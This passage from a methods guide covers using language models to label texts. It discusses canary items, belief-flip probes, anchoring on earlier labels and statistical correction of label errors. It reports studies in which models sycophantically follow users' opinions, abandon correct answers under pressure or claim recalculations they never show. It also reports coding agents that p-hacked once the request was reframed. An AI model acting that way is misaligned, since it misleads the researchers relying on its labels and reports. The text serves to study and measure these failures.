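If canary items look different from the rest of the corpus, a model might treat them differently, as the crowd workers did when metadata gave away the gold questions. A researcher can test for this by asking people or another model to pick out the canary items from a mixture. If they succeed more often than chance, something in the style or format makes the items recognizable. Newer models may also have seen items that have been public for years, such as those in LLMBar, during training.

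For some constructs, people don't agree on a correct label, so there is no answer for a cue to contradict. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a method for checking whether a model labels as well as people do. When human agreement is very low, even a model whose labels carry no information can pass, so the paper recommends using the method only when agreement is at least 0.2. Canary items need far more agreement, because each one depends on a single correct label.

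An answer taken from an official record can still be disputed. All four of Shah and colleagues' judges flagged a decoy in which a newer standard introduced a new version of a protocol. According to the index, the newer standard only updated the older one. But someone asking which document specifies the protocol might reasonably want the new version, so these false alarms may not be mistakes.

A canary set detects only the cues that someone thought to include. If the vision-language researchers had tested length alone, they would have found a 33-point gap for GPT-4o and missed the 59-point gap for informativeness. After they made the answers equally long, the informativeness gap was still about 45 points.

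Unplanned cues can also get into the controls. Shah and colleagues matched their decoys, which were updates, to the real replacements by title and date, among other features. They noticed only after running the experiment that when the titles matched, a replacement usually repeated much of the old document's abstract, while an update did not. The judges may have used that resemblance to tell replacements from decoys. The best way to find such cues is to read the model's mistakes on ordinary texts, because a feature that many of the mistakes share can become the cue in the next set of canary items.

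## What does a belief-flip probe show, and what does it miss?

Many borderline texts have no correct label, so they can't serve as canary items, but a belief-flip probe can still use them. The researcher has the model label the same text under prompts that state opposite opinions about it, and checks whether the label changes to match the opinion.

The probe tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or tell them what they seem to want to hear. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues that traced part of this tendency to training on human ratings, which often reward agreement over correctness.

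A belief-flip probe shows whether stated opinions change the labels, but not whether they make the labels worse. In one large experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers much more readily than right ones when a user disagreed, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite. The best evidence from labelling itself is less reassuring, because GPT-4.1 corrected half as many mistakes when it saw a wrong earlier label.

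### How opinions get into a labelling prompt

Few researchers tell a model which label they want, but the prompt can reveal it anyway. Background such as "we expect companies under pressure from activists to make vaguer climate promises" reveals the hypothesis and which companies' promises the researcher expects to be labeled vague. A prompt that asks the model to check an earlier coder's work contains that coder's label. A researcher who replies "Are you sure?" to a questionable label has expressed doubt about it, even if they only wanted a second look.

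Camuffo and colleagues list belief-flip probes among their quick checks for a model's biases. Their main text doesn't set out the steps, but the design of the persona flip test carries over:

1. Draw a sample of items, for example 100, including some borderline ones.
2. Write three prompts that differ in one sentence. One has no opinion, one says "I think this text is positive", and one says "I think this text is negative".
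3. Label every item under every prompt in separate queries, with repeated draws and several wordings.
4. Subtract the share of positive labels under the unfavourable opinion from the share under the favourable one. The difference is the stance effect.
5. Count how many individual labels follow the opinion and how many go against it.

Here is an invented result for 100 items.

| Opinion in the prompt | Items labelled positive | Change from no opinion |
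|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | – |
| Favourable | 62% | +12 points |
| Unfavourable | 41% | −9 points |

The stance effect is 62 − 41 = 21 points.

With only the favourable prompt, the researcher would see a 12-point rise but could not attribute it to agreement, because any extra sentence might make this model more positive. If the unfavourable opinion had also raised the share, to 60%, the stance effect would be only 2 points, and the direction of the opinion would hardly matter.

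Without the neutral prompt, the researcher would not know which opinion had changed the labels. If the share under the neutral prompt were 61%, nearly all of the 21 points would come from the unfavourable opinion. The neutral prompt also provides a baseline for a researcher who discovers too late that the original prompt revealed the hypothesis.

The stance effect is a net figure, so it helps to look at individual items too. Suppose that, of 100 items, 25 are positive only under the favourable opinion and 4 are positive only under the unfavourable one, a net effect of 21 points. If rerunning an identical prompt changes 8% of labels, about 4 in each direction, the 4 items that changed in the opposite direction are probably noise. The 95% interval for the stance effect runs from about 11 to 31 points, so 100 items are enough to detect an effect of this size but not to measure it precisely.

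A disclosed hypothesis usually predicts a difference between groups, so its effect may not show in the overall share of labels. The sentence about climate promises might raise the share of "vague" labels by 10 points for companies under pressure and lower it by 10 points for the others. If the two groups were the same size, the overall share would not change. The researcher should therefore run the probe with the hypothesis, with its reverse and with no hypothesis, and calculate the effect separately for each group.

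### What happens when the model sees an earlier label?

In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran something close to a belief-flip probe on two models that are now old, GPT-3.5 and FlanT5-XXL. They told the models that a certain kind of person had annotated an English social media post as hateful, or as non-hateful, then asked them to label the post as hateful or not. These are some of the results for GPT-3.5.

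| Supposed earlier annotator | Posts labelled hateful after a "hateful" label | After a "non-hateful" label | Stance effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary person | 77% | 38% | 39 points |
| Woman | 72% | 35% | 37 points |
| Man | 70% | 44% | 26 points |
| White person | 69% | 57% | 12 points |
| Conservative | 63% | 56% | 7 points |

FlanT5-XXL almost always followed the "non-hateful" label, marking at most 3% of posts as hateful whoever the supposed annotator was. After a "hateful" label, it marked 39% to 61% as hateful. About 45% of the posts were hateful according to the dataset.

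The earlier labels were invented and the same for every post, so they contained no information about any particular post. The closest thing to a neutral control was a prompt that gave no earlier label and told GPT-3.5 to imagine being a woman or a man. As a woman, it labelled 54% of posts hateful, about midway between the two figures in the table. As a man, it labelled 46% hateful, close to the figure after a "non-hateful" label. This is only a rough baseline, because taking on a role can also change the labels. In a separate test, Masud and colleagues gave the models invented percentages of annotators who had found a post hateful, and the labels changed with the percentages.

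Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, used a newer model and a real labelling task. A company's system had to decide whether 441 messages complied with the rules for a campaign, were drifting away from them, or contained prohibited content. People had labelled all the messages. An older classifier, Llama 3 8B, had labelled only 219 of them correctly. GPT-4.1 then labelled each message with no earlier label in the prompt, and again with a wrong one. For the messages the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers picked a wrong label at random.

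| Messages | GPT-4.1 correct, no earlier label | GPT-4.1 correct, wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|
| 222 that the classifier got wrong | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| 219 that the classifier got right | 76.3% | 68.5% |

In the first group, the number of corrected mistakes fell from 48 to 25. In the second, GPT-4.1 labelled 167 messages correctly on its own, then changed 17 of those labels (10.2%) to match the wrong one given in the prompt. Saying that the message was a revision, without giving a label, had almost no effect on corrections. However, the prompt with the label also contained an attempt number, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the label's effect.

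It also didn't include any correct earlier labels. In practice the classifier was right about half the time, and seeing correct labels would probably have prevented some of GPT-4.1's mistakes. The results show that wrong labels do harm, but not whether GPT-4.1 would have been less accurate overall if it had seen all of the classifier's labels.

A warning to disregard the earlier evaluation helped in this task. With the warning, accuracy in the second group was 74.4% whether or not the prompt included the wrong label. But the same warning did not help when GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5. Including an earlier score below 4 in the prompt lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore advise removing earlier scores and labels from the prompt where possible.

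### Corrections and capitulations

A model that changes its answer after a user disagrees may be correcting a mistake or capitulating, which means abandoning a right answer. A flip rate counts both. These invented models each label 100 items as yes or no, get 70 right, and change 20 labels when challenged.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels corrected | 17 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Right labels abandoned | 3 of 70 | 17 of 70 |
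| Flip rate | 20% | 20% |
| Accuracy before the challenge | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy after the challenge | 84% | 56% |

Challenging model 1 is a cheap way to improve its labels, while challenging model 2 ruins them.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found real models that differ in this way. They tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 replays. Each replay contained a question, an answer (usually the model's own), one line from the user, and a request for a final answer. A matched control omitted only the user's line. The effect of a line is the share of answers that changed with it minus the share that changed without it.

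The control matters because models also change their answers when nobody disagrees. On the longest arithmetic problems, Haiku 4.5 changed about 26% of its answers when simply asked again. An ordinary flip rate would have included these changes as sycophancy.

Six of the models worked on arithmetic problems with a known answer. Each had to track two counters through many rounds of simple rules and say whether one counter ended above or below a threshold. The user's line then supported the opposite answer, for example "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was larger".

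After this line, Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. The gap was 65 points when the user said only "I don't think your answer is right". After the stated opinion, Haiku 4.5 instead gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. A model tends to return to its usual answer whatever the user says, so Huang and Zhang averaged the results over problems the model usually got right and problems it usually got wrong.

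The written replies help explain the difference. Without a comment from the user, 15% of Sonnet's replies contained new calculations. With four of the six polite comments, 70% to 91% did, and most of those replies ended with the correct answer. Haiku often left out calculations. Among its replies to the stated opinion, 98% of those without calculations switched sides. In one of those, Haiku wrote that it would recalculate, but showed no steps and gave a new wrong number.

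Researchers can tell corrections from capitulations only when they know the right label. They can report the two separately if they run the probe on canary items or on texts that people have already labelled.

### Opinions and challenges affect different models

Huang and Zhang's other questions had no agreed correct answer. The models classified the narrator's action in each of 240 short first-person stories as wrong or acceptable. The table shows how much two kinds of comment increased the share of changed verdicts.

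| Model | User is "fairly confident" of the opposite verdict | User says "I don't think your answer is right" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

The first comment asserts a verdict, while the second only challenges the answer. Huang and Zhang ranked the models by how much each comment moved them. On average, the rankings correlated at 0.82 between different assertions and 0.88 between different polite challenges, but at −0.01 between an assertion and a challenge. A belief-flip probe uses an assertion, so it is little help in predicting how a model will react to "Are you sure?", and a researcher who plans to challenge doubtful labels has to test that separately.

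Some of the strongest models hardly reacted to either. Claude Opus 5 barely changed its answers, and GPT-6 Astra changed 2 of its 24,000 answers in the main test. These results suggest that models can avoid this simple kind of sycophancy, though one-line comments about short stories are a mild test.

Sonnet 5 moved more when the user was certain (31.2 points) than when the user was hesitant (18.5), but Haiku 4.5 moved less when the user was certain (10.8) than when the user was hesitant (35.6). A probe with a single wording could therefore make either model look more sycophantic than the other.

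As with roles, opinions had the largest effect on borderline items. Averaged over ten models, the effect of the fairly confident opinion was about 40 points larger on items where a model's own answers were divided than on items where all 21 of its earlier answers agreed. But there were so many clear items that they still contributed about half of the total effect in the three models whose answers changed most. A probe that left out clear items would therefore miss much of the change in a typical corpus.

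The form of the question also matters, because many codebooks use yes-or-no questions. Huang and Zhang asked both "Was the action wrong?" and "Was the action acceptable?" A consistent model answers yes to exactly one of these, so its two yes rates should add up to 100%. Pressure from the user often moved the models towards "no" on both. With GPT-5 mini, the fairly confident opinion lowered the sum by 22.8 points. If a codebook asks only "Is this comment toxic?", part of what looks like agreement with the user may be a general shift towards "no". Asking the question both ways and averaging the results removes much of the effect of this shift.

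### What if the user gives an argument?

In some labelling systems, one model reviews another's label and the reasons given for it. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily such reasons can mislead a model. The researchers had seven models write arguments for the wrong options in 2,052 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. Each model then answered the questions afresh. When a model answered correctly, the researchers showed it one of its own arguments for a wrong option, without saying who wrote it, and asked it to answer again.

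The models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5 35B) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. On average, ten-sentence arguments were hardly more effective than one-sentence arguments. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the abandonment rate for all seven models, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5 4B. Giving a model its own earlier explanation to review may therefore make an earlier mistake harder to correct.

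These figures count only cases where a model gave up a correct answer, because Nikeghbal and colleagues never challenged a wrong one. A model that accepts every argument would score very badly, even though it would also accept every good argument against its mistakes. The flip rates also include any answers that would have changed if the researchers had just repeated the question. The models ran with their reasoning modes off.

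### Asking for reassurance

An opinion can also come with an appeal for support. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) presented the same material to nine open-weight models in eight versions. One was neutral, others added confidence, doubt, distress or a request for reassurance, and the last told the model to judge independently.

One of their tasks closely resembles labelling. The models read a statement containing an unsupported assumption and answered "agree" or "disagree". In a test on some of the statements, a request for reassurance raised the share of "agree" answers by 22 percentage points, and an instruction to judge independently lowered it by 20. Other wordings of the request and the instruction gave similar results. Expressing distress made almost no difference on this task, though it made the models somewhat more lenient when they judged people's behaviour in personal conflicts.

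Every "agree" counted as sycophantic, and the test had no comparable statements that a model should agree with. The instruction to judge independently might therefore have made the models more careful, or just more inclined to disagree. Matched controls in which the user is right would distinguish the two.

Huang and colleagues also calculate a sensitivity score for each item. If a model agrees with the user under k of the eight versions, the score is the share of pairs of versions with different answers:

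score = k(8 − k) / 28

The score is 0.25 whether the model agrees once or seven times, and 0 whether it always agrees or never does. Like a flip rate, it measures instability but not its direction, so the researchers advise reporting it beside the neutral result and the separate effect of each sentence.

### Is labelling less prone to sycophancy than conversation?

A model labelling a text is probably less likely to hold back criticism of its author, because the author is usually absent. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Each model evaluated the narrator as a third party in one condition and received the post as a message from the user in the other. When a model had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, it withheld that criticism from the user in 27.7% (Claude Sonnet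 4.5) to 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of cases. Models rarely criticized the user after siding with the narrator as a third party.

Part of this gap has a simpler explanation. The third-party prompt asked for an evaluation, while the user's message contained only the post, so the model had less reason to pass judgement. A reply that took no side also counted as not blaming the user. Even so, it is sensible for a labelling prompt to present texts as other people's work and avoid phrases like "my essay" or "my coding".

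Research on data analysis is closer to the problem of a disclosed hypothesis. Balani and Panda had an unnamed model interpret summaries of four kinds of result: a real effect, an apparent effect with another explanation, a well-supported finding of no effect, and a study too small to settle the question. Each summary came with one of four instructions, and the model wrote 30 reports for each combination, 480 in all. These are the shares of reports that reached a wrong conclusion.

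| Result | Neutral | Be honest | Be brutally critical | Look for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Effect with another explanation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Well-supported lack of effect | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Study too small | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

The 97% fits the concern that a model will find what the researcher wants, but the 100% doesn't. Most of those reports did not claim a positive effect but erred in the opposite direction, treating a small study as good evidence of no effect.

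The two strong instructions also do more than state an opinion. The critical one told the model to focus only on weaknesses, so a one-sided report is partly the result of the model doing as it was told. Another model judged each report separately for a wrong conclusion and a slanted tone. Tone changed more widely than conclusions did. When the effect had another explanation, the critical instruction slanted the tone of 83% of reports, but none of them reached a wrong conclusion.

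Balani and Panda also describe a 2026 experiment by Asher and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, in which two coding agents refused direct requests for significant results. When the prompt described searching for such results as a way to report uncertainty, the agents tried many versions of the analysis and found larger effects. A hypothesis might likewise influence a labelling model more when the prompt mentions it as background than when the prompt openly asks for labels that support it.

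None of these experiments told a model the hypothesis and then had it label a corpus. A codebook rarely needs to state the hypothesis, so until someone runs that test, the cautious choice is to keep it from the model, as researchers often do with human coders.

### When should an opinion change the label?

*BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's opinion may be valid evidence, in which case changing the answer is rational. Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose the model gives a text a 70% chance of being positive, so the odds are 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. An expert coder who labels 80% of both positive and negative texts correctly says that it is negative. If the coder's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the new odds are:

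2.33 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.58

The probability that the text is positive falls to 37%, so the label should change. If the coder were no better than chance, the probability would stay at about 70% and the label should not change.

A stance effect of 21 points therefore does not prove sycophancy. The researcher assigns the opinions without regard to the text, but the model isn't told this and may treat them as informed. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) accordingly defines sycophancy as requiring a cue from the user, a shift towards it, and a resulting loss of quality in the answer. Applying this definition takes judgement. When three people applied it to 48 conversations, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.67 on the final verdict and only 0.46 on whether there was a cue.

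A researcher can test whether the model responds sensibly to evidence by varying the stated source of a suggested label. One prompt might attribute the label to a coder who was right in 90% of earlier checks, and another to a program that assigns labels at random. The model should change its uncertain labels in response to the coder but change none in response to the program. By this standard, GPT-3.5's behaviour in *Hate Personified* is hard to defend, because it followed a label attributed to a woman more than one attributed to a man, without any information about their accuracy.

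A label that the model changes after seeing a coder's label is no longer an independent second reading, even if the change is justified. Suppose that a model and a coder each label half of 100 texts positive and agree on 80, which gives a kappa of 0.60. If the model sees the coder's labels and adopts them for half of the 20 disputed texts, in equal numbers each way, kappa rises to 0.80. The higher kappa would look like better evidence that the labels are right, but the increase comes only from copying. It is better to collect both labels separately and combine them afterwards, either by giving more weight to the more accurate source or by sending disagreements to a third coder.

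## What do these errors do to findings drawn from the labels?

Most researchers label texts to compare them. They might ask whether one party's speeches are more hostile than another's, or whether famous investors back better-written business plans. If the model's mistakes differ between the groups being compared, the labels can show a difference that doesn't exist or hide one that does, even when most of the labels are right.

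In a large test with models from 2024 and 2025, even the best models' labels led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. Averaging the labels of several models reduces only the errors that the models don't share. It is more dependable to have people label a random sample of the texts, without seeing the model's labels, and use their labels to correct the result.

### A false gap from labels that are 86% accurate

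Suppose a researcher has 1,000 texts from famous sources and 1,000 from unknown ones, and wants to know which group has more positive texts. Actually, 40% of the texts in each group are positive. But the model is more likely to label a text positive when it carries a famous name, much as the models described earlier were biased towards prestigious sources.

| | Famous sources | Unknown sources |
|---|---|---|
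| Truly positive texts | 400 | 400 |
| Positive texts that the model catches | 360 (90%) | 340 (85%) |
| Negative texts that it labels positive | 120 (20%) | 60 (10%) |
| All texts that it labels positive | 480 (48%) | 400 (40%) |
| Accuracy | 84% | 88% |

The labels show a gap of 8 percentage points where there is none. The gap is 3.6 times its standard error, so a significance test would strongly reject chance as the explanation. The model's overall accuracy is 86%, which many researchers would consider good enough.

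In the unknown group, 60 false positives cancel out 60 missed positives, so the count of positives is right even though 12% of the labels are wrong. The famous group has 120 false positives and only 40 missed positives, so its count is 80 too high.

Collecting more texts makes the problem worse. With 10,000 texts per group, the false gap would still be 8 points, but z would rise to about 11.

A less accurate model can distort a comparison between groups less than a more accurate one, if its error rates are the same in both groups. If 40% of the items in each group were positive, a model that caught 80% of positives and wrongly flagged 20% of negatives would be only 80% accurate, but its labels would show a rate of 44% in both groups. Equal error rates can't create a gap, although they do shrink a real one. With this model, a real gap of 10 points would appear as 6.

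Unequal errors can also reverse a real difference. If 48% of the texts from unknown sources were truly positive, the model in the table would label 46% of them positive, compared with 48% of the texts from famous sources. The unknown sources' real lead of 8 points would become a deficit of 2.

### Why is high accuracy no guarantee?

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, give the general rule for a regression in which the model's label is the outcome:

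estimated effect = true effect + effect of the variable on the model's error

The error is the model's label minus the correct label, where a positive label is 1 and a negative label is 0. In the example, the error averages +0.08 for famous sources and 0 for unknown ones, and the difference is the false gap of 8 points. The bias can be positive or negative, depending on which group's labels are too high.

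Accuracy does limit the bias, because a group's share of positives can't be off by more than its error rate. The false gap in the example could therefore be at most 16 + 12 = 28 points, but many real effects are much smaller than that. Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model is safe for every possible study only if it labels every text correctly.

The label can also be the explanatory variable. Suppose that clearly written business plans raise $100,000 more than unclear ones, that half of all plans are clear, and that the model labels 80% of each kind correctly. Then 80% of the plans it labels clear are actually clear, as are 20% of the plans it labels unclear, so a study using these labels would find a difference of only $60,000. If a famous backer both attracts money and makes the model more likely to label a plan clear, the study could instead find a difference that is too large.

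Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label financial news headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral for the company. They gave each model nine prompts, some of which assigned a role such as "expert in finance", and then estimated how the labels related to the company's later stock returns. The estimates varied in size and even in direction across prompts and models, although the headlines and returns were the same each time. Results also differed greatly across prompts and models when the models labelled the policy topics of 10,000 bills from the US Congress.

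The comparison shows that a researcher who tried only one prompt could report a result that another reasonable prompt would contradict. We can't tell from it how much the roles contributed, because the model and format also changed.

### How often do models' labels lead to the wrong conclusion?

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how labelling errors affect findings in 37 labelling tasks from the social sciences. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels, then with labels from 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They treated the result from the human labels as correct.

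A model's labels can lead to a false difference, miss a real one or reverse it. The researchers combined these risks as follows:

overall risk = (false + missed + reversed) / 2

For GPT-4o, the overall risk is (26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%) / 2 = 31.2%. Dividing by 2 gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference.

| Source of labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
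|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

Random labels rarely produced a false difference, because their errors were unrelated to the groups. GPT-4o's labels produced one three times as often, which suggests that its errors differed between groups. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a real difference, the estimated size was off by 41% on average.

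These figures don't mean that a third of published findings based on such labels are wrong. About half of the hypotheses came from splitting texts by keyword rather than from the original data's own categories. A result also counted as wrong if it merely crossed the usual significance threshold, for example from p = 0.04 to p = 0.06. When the human labels gave a p-value close to 0.05, the risk of a false difference approached 70%. However, the researchers had removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, and the models might have done worse with those included.

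Larger models had a lower risk, but the improvement slowed as size increased. Going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters lowered the risk for Llama by almost 14 points, and going from 8 billion to 70 billion lowered it by 5 more. Choosing the model that best matched a sample of human labels lowered the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels lowered the risk to about 20%.

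More accurate labels generally carried less risk of a wrong conclusion, but there were exceptions. In one task, some labels had an F1 score of 93% and still carried a 50% risk. (F1 combines the share of a model's positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.) The risk was no lower on tasks where human coders agreed more, and adding examples or detail to the prompt made little difference to it.

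A dishonest researcher could also exploit the variation between models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%.

All 18 models are now old, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. But the remaining mistakes can still differ between groups, and Ludwig and colleagues' estimates varied widely even though their models included the newer GPT-5 mini.

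### The same answers can show a gain or a loss

When a model judges the quality of answers, the choice of judge can determine a study's findings. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give better answers when the prompt assigns them a role, such as cardiologist. The role was given to the model that wrote the answers, not to the judge.

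The researchers had four judges score 200 pairs of conversations using the same checklists. Each pair had one conversation with a role and one without. The table shows how much the role changed the average score on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Qwen3.5 397B | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, usable output | +0.49 | +0.63 | +0.60 | +0.52 |
| Expert depth | +0.35 | +0.37 | +0.28 | +0.05 |
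| Correct facts | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Consistency between turns | +0.11 | +0.12 | −0.45 | −0.40 |

A role would appear to make answers more consistent with Qwen or Gemini as the judge, and less consistent with GPT or Claude. The judges graded the same answers, so the difference must come from the judges. Chance may explain some of their disagreement about correct facts, where the effects are small, but it is much less likely to explain their disagreement about consistency.

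In the earlier example, the two groups are answers with and without a role, and at least some of the judges must make different errors in each. Qwen's item-by-item judgements of correct facts matched those of three human annotators fairly well, with kappas of 0.69 to 0.80, but the remaining errors could still favour one group.

Length may be one reason for such errors, since answers with a role were usually longer. Across the four Qwen models in the study, the role raised expert depth by 0.97 points overall but by only 0.46 among answers of similar length. The longer answers may have deserved some of their extra points. Ji and colleagues treat the effects on output and expert depth as reliable because all four judges agreed on their direction. Such agreement is a sensible minimum requirement, but four judges can share a bias.

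### When does averaging help?

One remedy for errors from a single model, role or prompt is to use many and average the results. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, using several language models, roles and prompts to evaluate two sets of 60 business models, one written by AI and one from a competition. Individual evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined rankings tended to resemble those of human experts. Averaging partly cancels errors that point in different directions, for example when an investor role favours one plan and a founder role favours another.

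But a similar ranking doesn't show that the scores are right. One of the measures of agreement was a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the business models, according to a summary from Harvard. The experts may also share some of the language models' biases, such as a preference for polished writing.

The false gap between famous and unknown sources shows what averaging can and can't fix. Suppose five models each have the error rates in the first table and the researcher takes the majority label.

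| Labels | Famous sources | Unknown sources | False gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 48.0% | 40.0% | 8.0 points |
| Majority of five, unrelated errors | 43.1% | 39.4% | 3.7 points |
| Majority of five, identical errors | 48.0% | 40.0% | 8.0 points |

The vote removes more than half of the gap if the five models' errors are unrelated, and adding more such models would bring the gap close to zero. But if all five make the same mistakes, the vote leaves the gap unchanged.

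Voting can make a shared mistake more likely. If a famous name gives each of five models a 60% chance of mislabelling a particular text, and the models vote independently, the majority will be wrong 68% of the time.

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Ludwig and colleagues expect different models' errors to be related, because the models' training data overlap. In the tutoring study by Cohn and colleagues, a majority vote of three models matched the human labels no better than the individual models did.

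Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, confirm that treating a majority label as the truth can bias a study. They propose instead to combine three or more models by estimating each model's error rates from the pattern of agreement between them. The error rates may vary with features of the text, such as its length or difficulty. The method needs no human labels, but it works only if the models' errors are unrelated among texts with the same features and correct label.

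This is a strong assumption, because the result will still be biased if an ambiguous phrase misleads all the models and the measured features don't capture it. Egami and Shin recommend using models from different families and randomly varying the prompts to make the assumption more plausible. With more than three models, the researcher can also test it. Their method makes the most sense where human labels are unavailable, because human labels allow a correction without any assumption about the models' errors.

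### Correcting the result with a validation sample

A validation sample is a subset of the corpus that people label. It shows how far the model's labels are off in each group, and the researcher can subtract that amount:

corrected share = M − (m − h)

M is the share of the whole group that the model labels positive. In the validation sample, m is the share that the model labels positive, and h is the share that people label positive.

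Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen texts from each group in the example. On average, the model labels 48% of the sample from the famous group positive, and people label 40% positive. The corrected share is 48 − (48 − 40) = 40%. In the unknown group, both figures are 40%, so the corrected share is 40 − (40 − 40) = 40% and the false gap between the groups disappears.

The researcher has to correct each group's share separately. Over both groups together, the model's share is 4 points too high. Subtracting 4 points from each group's share would give 44% and 36%, which leaves the gap at 8 points.

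The correction also gives a more honest picture of the uncertainty. These are the average results for the example.

| Method | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels for 2,000 texts | +8 points | +3.7 to +12.3 |
| Human labels for 400 texts | 0 points | −9.6 to +9.6 |
| Model's labels with correction | 0 points | −7.8 to +7.8 |

The model's labels alone give the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true value. With the correction, the interval is about a fifth narrower than with human labels alone, the same gain that about 105 extra human labels per group would give. But the corrected study would still miss a real gap of 8 points about half the time, so it would need a larger validation sample to detect a gap that size reliably.

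*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) applies a version of this correction to individual texts, so that the corrected labels can be used in a regression. The method is called *design-based supervised learning*. In its simplest form, texts that nobody checked keep the model's label, 1 or 0. Here people check one text in five, so each error they find counts five times. A false positive becomes 1 − 5 = −4, and a missed positive becomes 0 + 5 = 5. The famous sample contains 24 false positives and 8 missed positives on average, so the corrected labels add up to 480 − 120 + 40 = 400, the correct total. The full method first trains a separate program to predict the human label from the model's label and other information, which can make the result more precise.

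*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) also uses the human labels to measure how the model's errors shift the result, then adjusts the estimate and its confidence interval. *PPI++* (2023) extends this method with a setting for how much the estimate relies on the model's labels. If those labels are uninformative, the estimate relies mainly on the human ones.

The methods require proper sampling, but not an accurate model. For design-based supervised learning, every text must have some chance of being selected for checking, and the researcher must know that chance. The researcher can check difficult texts more often, as long as the calculation gives them correspondingly less weight. A researcher who checks only texts that look wrong can't use the method, because the errors in the other texts remain unknown.

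Correction also makes it harder to get a desired result by trying different prompts. Ludwig and colleagues point out that the corrected figures are all estimates of the same quantity, the result that human labels for every text would give.

### Is correction better than using human labels alone?

The case for correcting for label errors is strong when human labels are scarce. Egami and colleagues simulated a study in which 90% of the labels were accurate. Without correction, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

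Ludwig and colleagues used the congressional bills, which trained annotators had already labelled by topic. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 bills and used the human labels for only 250 bills in each. The uncorrected estimates were often far off. The corrected estimates were almost unbiased, and their intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. For every combination of topic, model and prompt, the corrected estimates also had a smaller average error than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with a validation sample of 125 bills.

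*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) also found that both kinds of correction beat human labels alone on average across four datasets. Design-based supervised learning usually did best, but on a dataset about misinformation it did worse than human labels alone, and the researchers could not explain why. The methods became unstable with fewer than 200 human labels.

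The advantage of correction shrinks as the number of human labels grows. In regressions on the steps of mathematical solutions, *LUCID* (2026) found that correction reduced the error more than sevenfold with 200 expert labels. With about 1,200, expert labels alone did as well as correction, and with several thousand they did slightly better.

Baumann and colleagues are more sceptical of the corrections. In their tests, correcting the labels reduced false differences to roughly the expected rate, but real differences were missed up to 60 percentage points more often than with uncorrected labels. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance between false and missed differences.

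The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Baumann and colleagues counted whether a result reached significance, while the others mostly measured the distance from the true value. An uncorrected estimate reaches significance more easily because its interval is too narrow. Correction widens the interval, which partly explains why corrected estimates miss more differences. That can't explain why human labels alone did better than corrected model labels. However, many of Baumann and colleagues' datasets were small, so 1,000 human labels often covered much of the corpus and model labels could add little.

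The correction therefore makes most sense for a large corpus with a few hundred human labels. If people can label a large part of the corpus, the model's labels may not be worth the added complexity.

### The human labels need to be independent

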